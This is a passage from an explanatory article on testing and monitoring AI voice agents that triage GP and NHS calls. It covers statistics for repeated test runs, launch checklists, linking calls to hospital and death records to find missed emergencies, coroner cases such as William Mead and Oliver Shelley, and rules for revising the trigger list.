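These calculations require independent cases, and repeated runs of one vignette aren't independent. A phrase list that lacks "a van parked on my chest" will miss that caller in all 30 runs. If the list does include the phrase, 30 successes don't show whether it would catch a caller who describes a tight belt. In the peer review file for the ChatGPT Health paper, one reviewer raised the same objection, pointing out that 960 runs aren't 960 real tests if most of the variations barely affect the answer.

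Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per vignette and *ρ* measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten vignettes, 30 runs of each and a *ρ* of 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 19 independent cases, and zero misses would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14%. Fixed rules give the same result every time on the same text, so *ρ* is 1 and the 300 runs count as only ten cases.

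In the psychiatric study, the chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergency messages, but those messages came from only 28 vignettes. After allowing for related cases and repeated use of the same chatbots, Weilnhammer and colleagues estimated a true miss rate between 1.8% and 15.9%. Treating the messages as independent would have given a narrower range of about 4% to 8%.

Repeating a test call is still useful for finding unreliable behaviour. An agent that fails to escalate a particular call one time in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single test of that call, but only a 35% chance of passing ten in a row.

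### A launch checklist

These criteria are for an imaginary practice, and its clinical safety officer would have to approve the numbers. Before patients use the agent in a supervised trial, the practice should confirm that:

- The agent takes the required action for every trigger in ten runs out of ten, with at least 20 wordings per trigger, including some that the developers have never seen.
- It acts on all of 300 different recorded emergencies in which the caller mentions a listed finding.
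- In silent running, it misses no more emergencies than the nurses do, and it flags no more calls than the nurses on duty can answer within five minutes.
- Separate results for each language, for strong accents and for impaired speech show that these callers reach a person when the agent can't understand them.
- Actors have rung by day, at night and at the weekend, and every flagged call has reached a person within its time limit.
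- Calls still reach a person when the testers switch off the detector, block the transcript, leave the nurse's phone unanswered or cut the line.
- The supplier has agreed not to change the model, its instructions or the speech software without repeating the tests.
- A named clinician on each shift can send all calls to staff at once, without asking the supplier.

The silent-running comparison will be rough at a single practice, because it will include too few emergencies to rule out a real difference. The supervised trial should therefore start in the daytime, with a clinician listening to every call. That clinician should send all calls back to staff if any of these things happens:

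- A caller plainly reports a listed finding and the agent carries on booking or ends the call.
- A flagged caller reaches nobody within the time limit.
- The detector fails and calls don't divert automatically.
- A patient dies or comes to serious harm after a call that the agent handled, until a review has established whether the call contributed.
- Flagged callers wait longer than five minutes on two shifts in a row.
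- The agent misses a third emergency among the first 50, even if the callers used unusual wording and the clinician caught every one.

The limit of three misses is a compromise. It would stop an agent with a true miss rate of 10% about 89% of the time, but would also wrongly stop one with a true miss rate of 2% about 8% of the time. If 2% of calls are emergencies, it would take about 2,500 supervised calls to reach the first 50 emergencies. A practice that can't spare a clinician to listen to that many calls should join a larger trial or wait for the results of one.

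## Checking the live service and revising the list

False alarms come to light when a nurse takes the call and finds nothing wrong, but missed emergencies leave no such record, so someone has to look for them. Suppose the agent passes its trial, then one Tuesday mishears the man with the tight chest and moves his appointment from Thursday to Friday. The call log records a completed two-minute booking. If he dies of a heart attack on Wednesday, the log stays the same, and on Friday the practice notes that he missed his appointment.

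### Why reviewing flagged calls isn't enough

Imagine two practices that each take 100 calls.

| | Practice A | Practice B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls flagged | 27 | 27 |
| Emergencies among the flagged calls | 9 | 9 |
| Emergencies among the 73 unflagged calls | 1 | 9 |
| Positive predictive value | 33% | 33% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |

Practice B's system misses half of its emergencies, and the missed ones are all in unflagged calls. A reviewer who listens only to flagged calls will find nine emergencies in 27 calls at each practice and conclude that the two systems work equally well.

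Listening to a random sample of unflagged calls is a weak way to check for missed emergencies. In the earlier 1,000-call example, the stricter setting flags 19 emergencies and misses one. Over 30 such nights it flags 570 and misses 30, which are scattered among 26,490 unflagged calls. A reviewer who listens to 300 of those calls has about a 71% chance of finding no missed emergencies. Even then, up to 1% of unflagged calls could be emergencies. That would be about 265 misses, so sensitivity could be as low as 68%.

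The reviewer will find more misses by concentrating on suspicious calls, such as those where the agent failed to understand an answer, the caller asked for a person, or the transcript contains a body part and a word like "tight" or "funny". Missed appointments are worth checking too. Some of the sample should stay random, because a list of suspicious features covers only failures someone has already thought of. If the reviewer hears every suspicious call but only one in 50 of the rest, each miss found among the rest counts as 50 in the estimate.

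### Linking calls to later records

A more efficient method is to start from the patients who became seriously ill and work back to their calls. The service matches each caller's identity to ambulance, emergency department, hospital and death records. Death records are essential for finding people who died at home. The service should check more than one period after the call, such as 48 hours and seven days, because a short period misses conditions that develop slowly and a long one picks up unrelated illness. Sexton's team linked nearly 99,000 English calls to hospital records, so the method works on a large scale. A single practice may need its regional health body to do the matching.

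A clinician then listens to the call from each patient who had a serious event. To limit hindsight bias, the service should mix in calls from patients who stayed well, without telling the clinician which are which. The clinician's finding determines what needs to change.

| What the clinician hears | What failed |
|---|---|
| The caller reported a listed finding and the agent carried on booking | Speech recognition or the detector |
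| The caller reported a worrying finding that no trigger covers | The list |
| The caller didn't mention the symptom and the agent never asked | The questions |
| The caller misunderstood a question and gave the wrong answer | The wording of the question |
| The system flagged the call but nobody took it in time | The handoff |
| Nothing in the call pointed to an emergency | Possibly nothing |

Few evaluations of automated triage have followed patients in this way. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found only four studies of real patients, all using rule-based tools. None of the four reported a serious adverse event, but none assessed adverse events. Three compared the tool with a nurse or doctor. The fourth, by Judson and colleagues, checked a Covid-19 self-triage tool against emergency department visits within 48 hours. Sixteen patients visited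 one, and the tool had failed to recommend emergency care for two of them. With so few patients, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 62% to 98.5%.

Repeat callers are worth reviewing even when they don't appear in hospital records. Pulse reported that Alexander Davidson, 17, had four NHS 111 phone assessments, two hospital admissions and three contacts with his GP before he died of an infected pancreatic pseudocyst in February 2018. The coroner thought different treatment was unlikely to have saved him, but said he might have misunderstood medical terms in the questions and so misreported his symptoms. A reviewer who heard any one of his calls might have found no fault in how the call-taker handled it.

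The search should also cover other services. Theo Tuikubulau, aged three, died of sepsis on 8 July 2022 after his mother had made several calls to 999 and 111 over three days. According to the *Theo Tuikubulau Prevention of Future Deaths Report* (2026), an inquest heard that two triage systems in use were likely to send different ambulance responses for breathing problems. A practice that searches only its own log would find just one call for a patient like Theo.

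### What deployed services have published

Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is extending a voice agent to all eight of its locations after a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, according to Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*. Yesil (2026), in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*, reports that the share fell from 75% to 26% and that the agent, Sage from Ellipsis Health, is projected to save 7,200 hours of staff time a year.

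Out of every 100 calls, then, about 49 that used to go straight to a nurse no longer do. That reduction would be the same whether all 49 callers wanted to change an appointment or one of them had a fever during chemotherapy. Yesil similarly warns that fewer calls to nurses don't mean safer decisions and that automated intake has to catch a low-grade fever. His account gives no figure for missed emergencies.

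The published results for the NHS App's AI triage tool have a similar gap. In July 2026, NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* announced that a trial at a Sussex GP practice had cut the number of people queuing on the phone by 29%. The tool is due to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and all users of the app by April 2028. The announcement doesn't include the number of emergencies the tool missed or state whether anyone counted them.

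Even the 29% is hard to assess. The newsletter Trust the Evidence reports in *The Miracle Statistic Revisited* (2026) that NHS England eventually traced it to an unpublished internal evaluation, which compared phone data from five-month periods before and after the tool's introduction. Changes in staffing, season or the number of appointments could also have shortened the queue. The newsletter has asked the Office for Statistics Regulation to look into the claim.

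The preprint that Trust the Evidence found on the Sussex pilot appears to be *Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence vs General Practitioners Decision-Making in Same-Day Appointments Triage*. It compared Visiba Triage's urgency ratings with those of GPs for 649 patients who had asked for a same-day appointment. The software and the GPs agreed in 83.7% of cases across eight urgency levels, and the GPs rated none of the cases that the software rated non-urgent as emergencies.

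That is encouraging, but the study compared the software's decisions with GPs' opinions rather than with what happened to the patients. If the software and the GP both underestimated a heart attack, that would count as agreement. The study may also have included few emergencies. If 2% of the 649 patients had one, that would be 13 people, and zero misses among 13 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 21%.

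It also matters whether a clinician reads every request. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) describes a tool that summarises the patient's answers for a clinician, who reviews them before anyone contacts the patient. NHS England's announcement describes a tool that either does this or itself directs patients to a service. When the tool directs patients itself, a mistake may go unnoticed, just as with a voice agent that books an appointment.

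Building Better Healthcare's *NHS study reveals 73% reduction in GP practice waiting times* also reports headline access results for another English triage system, including a fall in the wait for pre-bookable appointments from 11 days to 3 and 47% fewer calls at peak hours. Shorter waits can make patients safer, but a service could achieve them while missing more emergencies.

### The Oxford and RAND Europe evaluation

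An independent team from the University of Oxford and the research institute RAND Europe is studying AI triage in the NHS. Its nine-month evaluation, described in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026), should finish by the end of January 2027. The team will review the literature, survey suppliers, interview patients and staff, observe how practices use the tools, and hold workshops on what good AI triage would look like. In early conversations with 20 people in the field, the team heard that it can be hard to judge how robust these tools are beyond what their advertising claims.

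The evaluation should explain how practices monitor their tools and why some stop using them. It won't supply the missing figure, because it studies how services put the technology into practice and, according to its protocol, does not focus on metrics. RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* does list a question about what monitoring could help services decide whether to keep using a tool. The answer could lead others to count missed emergencies.

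A University of Manchester study comes closer to measuring performance. Its *AI Triage Accuracy Protocol* (2025) examines whether AI triage of online requests stays accurate over time and across regions. But the study's overall aim is to replicate clinicians' decisions, so it could also count a mistake as a success if the AI and the clinicians both made it.

### William Mead

William Mead, a one-year-old from Penryn in Cornwall, died of sepsis on 14 December 2014 after a long chest infection. His mother had called NHS 111 the day before. She told the BBC, The Independent reported, that the service classed his condition as non-urgent and promised a callback within six hours. A doctor rang after three hours, and William's mother found him dead just after eight the next morning.

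NHS England's investigation found failures at several stages, including some before the call. GPs had not diagnosed him, and the investigators cited pressure on GPs to prescribe fewer antibiotics and send fewer patients to hospital.

Pulse's *NHS 111 'not sensitive enough' to pick up potentially fatal conditions* reports that the list failed because the NHS Pathways questions were not sensitive enough to red flags for sepsis, such as a sudden drop in temperature. A single low or normal reading can seem reassuring in a child who has had a fever, so a trigger has to compare two readings to catch the drop, much as the draft asthma trigger compares two moments.

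The call-taker had no clinical training and followed the software. BBC News' *NHS 111 'missed chances to save sepsis baby William Mead'* reports that the investigators thought a medic would probably have recognised William's cries as those of a child in distress. A voice agent that works only from a transcript would have had no access to the cries.

Healthcare Leader notes that the out-of-hours doctor rang back in half the promised time but couldn't see the details of William's GP visits since October. The handoff failed, but an audit that checked only whether callbacks were on time would have passed it.

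In its May 2016 response, NHS England accepted that the sensitivity of the 111 questions for sepsis needed review. NHS Pathways examined its other recent incidents involving sepsis in young children, then delayed a software release to include changes. One change concerned a question for babies and toddlers about whether the child is "severely ill". The investigators also recommended progress on sharing patient records, which changes to the questions could not replace.

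### Oliver Shelley

The parents of Oliver Shelley, who died of meningococcal septicaemia, rang 999 at 14:51 on 22 July 2024. They feared meningitis and reported vomiting, a reduced level of consciousness and a rash that didn't fade under pressure. According to the coroner's report, *Oliver Shelley* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary), the call-taker started the NHS Pathways questions but couldn't decide which symptom to put first, and at 14:57 asked for support and whether the system had a meningitis pathway. The call ended at 15:51 with a promise to ring back within 20 minutes, but the callback took more than an hour.

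The parents named the disease and gave three of its signs, which is about as clear as a caller can be. The coroner criticised the lack of a sepsis pathway, which would make this a failure of the list. According to NHS England's reply (2026), the coroner was also concerned that the title "emergency medical advisor" may mislead the public, because these call-takers generally have no medical or nursing qualifications. The call-taker also got stuck choosing among the symptoms, which a clinician might have found easier. The callback then came too late to correct the problem quickly.

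These problems need different changes. A new sepsis pathway helps only if call-takers know when to choose it, while removing the need to choose would help with any illness that has several alarming symptoms. An automated system that has to pick one flowchart could have the same trouble choosing. A trigger list avoids this because any listed finding prompts escalation.

In other cases, a new trigger would have made little difference. Hannah Royle died in July 2020 after two calls to NHS 111. The coroner found in the *Hannah Royle Prevention of future deaths report* (2021) that the call handlers had not completed the algorithm correctly or allowed for her disabilities and her inability to speak for herself. A later handler could also have skipped any questions the practice added in response.

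### Who may change the list, and on what evidence

Anyone should be able to propose a change, including receptionists, patients' families and the supplier, because the people who notice a gap are often not the ones who wrote the list. Approval needs to be much narrower. A practice could use a smaller version of the independent oversight that NHS England (2026) describes for NHS Pathways, with these draft rules:

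| Change | Who approves it | Evidence | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording for an existing trigger | The trigger's owner | A call in which the system missed that wording, and a clean replay | One week |
| New trigger | Owner, clinical lead and clinical safety officer | A guideline or a confirmed miss, with a count of extra emergencies and false alarms on old calls | One month |
| Urgent trigger after a serious miss | Clinical lead alone | One credible case, and a quick check that other triggers still work | Same day, with a full review within a month |
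| Narrowing or removing a trigger | Owner, clinical lead and clinical safety officer | Outcomes of the calls that only this trigger flagged | No deadline |

An urgent trigger should bring in a nurse unless the finding clearly calls for an ambulance, because nobody has yet measured how often it gives false alarms. If the software can't be changed safely within a day, the practice can send the whole group of callers, such as everyone who rings about a child under two, to staff in the meantime.

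Every call record should include the versions of the trigger list, the speech recogniser, the language model and the model's instructions used on that call. Without these, a reviewer who finds a missed stroke from March can't tell whether the April update has fixed the problem. The practice must also be able to restore the previous version of each within minutes.

### Replaying old calls after a change

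The practice or its supplier should run a fixed set of recorded calls through the new version after any change to the list, the speech recogniser or the language model. The replay has to start from the audio, because stored transcripts contain the old recogniser's errors and would hide any new ones. The set should include every emergency the service has missed, along with a random sample of ordinary calls to measure false alarms.

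Two versions can catch the same number of emergencies but miss different ones. If the old version and a new language model each catch 291 of 300 recorded emergencies, the new model may still have missed six that the old version caught and made up the total with six others. A clinician should listen to the six newly missed calls, and the update should not go live if the caller plainly reported a listed finding in any of them.

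Developers who see the same calls after every update will gradually tune the system to them, so the practice should keep some of the calls hidden from developers and add new ones regularly. Replaying calls also can't test new questions that the model asks, so the practice has to repeat some of the pre-launch tests with simulated patients and actors.

Frequent updates make replay a lot of work. Shaw and colleagues note that in the United States, suppliers of some medical devices can agree with the regulator in advance on a plan that allows updates within set limits without a full new approval. Replay would still be needed under such a plan, which could make it a condition of every update.

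### Why lists grow and how to shorten them

A missed emergency can leave a family grieving and lead to an inquest and headlines, while 500 needless transfers only tire the nurses who take them. Coroners in England have a duty to report risks of future deaths, but they usually look at one death at a time and have no reason to estimate how many false alarms a new question would cause across millions of calls.

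Their reports therefore often point towards adding a question. HSJ's *Young children among 11 deaths sparking concerns over 111/999 software* reports 11 deaths since 2015 that raised concerns about NHS Pathways. After six-year-old Sebastian Hibberd died, the coroner noted that the software had no question about cold hands and feet for children over five, according to Patient Safety Learning (2019). The *Kenneth Cully Prevention of future deaths report* (2026) concerns a missing question about whether bleeding is under control. Each question may well be worth adding, but nobody can tell from one death how many other patients the question would help.

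Healthcare IT News' *Safety concerns raised about software used to triage NHS 111 calls* reports that NHS Digital changed the questions about agonal breathing (the gasping that can follow a cardiac arrest) in 2014, 2015, 2016 and 2017, but rejected a request for an extra tool because the tool might delay advice on resuscitation. That is the right kind of reason to refuse an addition, because a service has to weigh the patients it might help against those whose care it might delay.

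Reviewers should judge an old trigger, like a new one, by the calls that only it flagged. A trigger that has fired 2,000 times and found 40 emergencies may add nothing if other triggers also caught all 40, while one that has fired only 50 times may be the only trigger that catches a rare condition.

Removing a trigger requires more evidence than most practices will have. In the earlier example, the looser setting produced 245 false alarms for each extra emergency found. A practice that accepts this ratio should keep any trigger that does at least as well. To be reasonably confident that a trigger does worse, the practice would need about 740 calls in which it was the only trigger to fire and there was no emergency. At two such calls a week, that would take seven years, so practices need to pool their data or rely on research and expert opinion, as the Dutch board did when it dropped fluid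 from the ear as a trigger.

Even then, the practice should withdraw the trigger in steps. First, the nurse rings flagged callers back within an hour instead of taking an immediate transfer. If several months of these callbacks turn up no emergencies, the system stops acting on the trigger but still records when it would have fired, and the practice links those calls to later hospital and death records. If even one emergency is missed at either step, the practice restores the trigger until the three approvers have reviewed the case. The practice keeps the entry on file with the reason for its removal, so that anyone who later proposes the same trigger can see why it was dropped.
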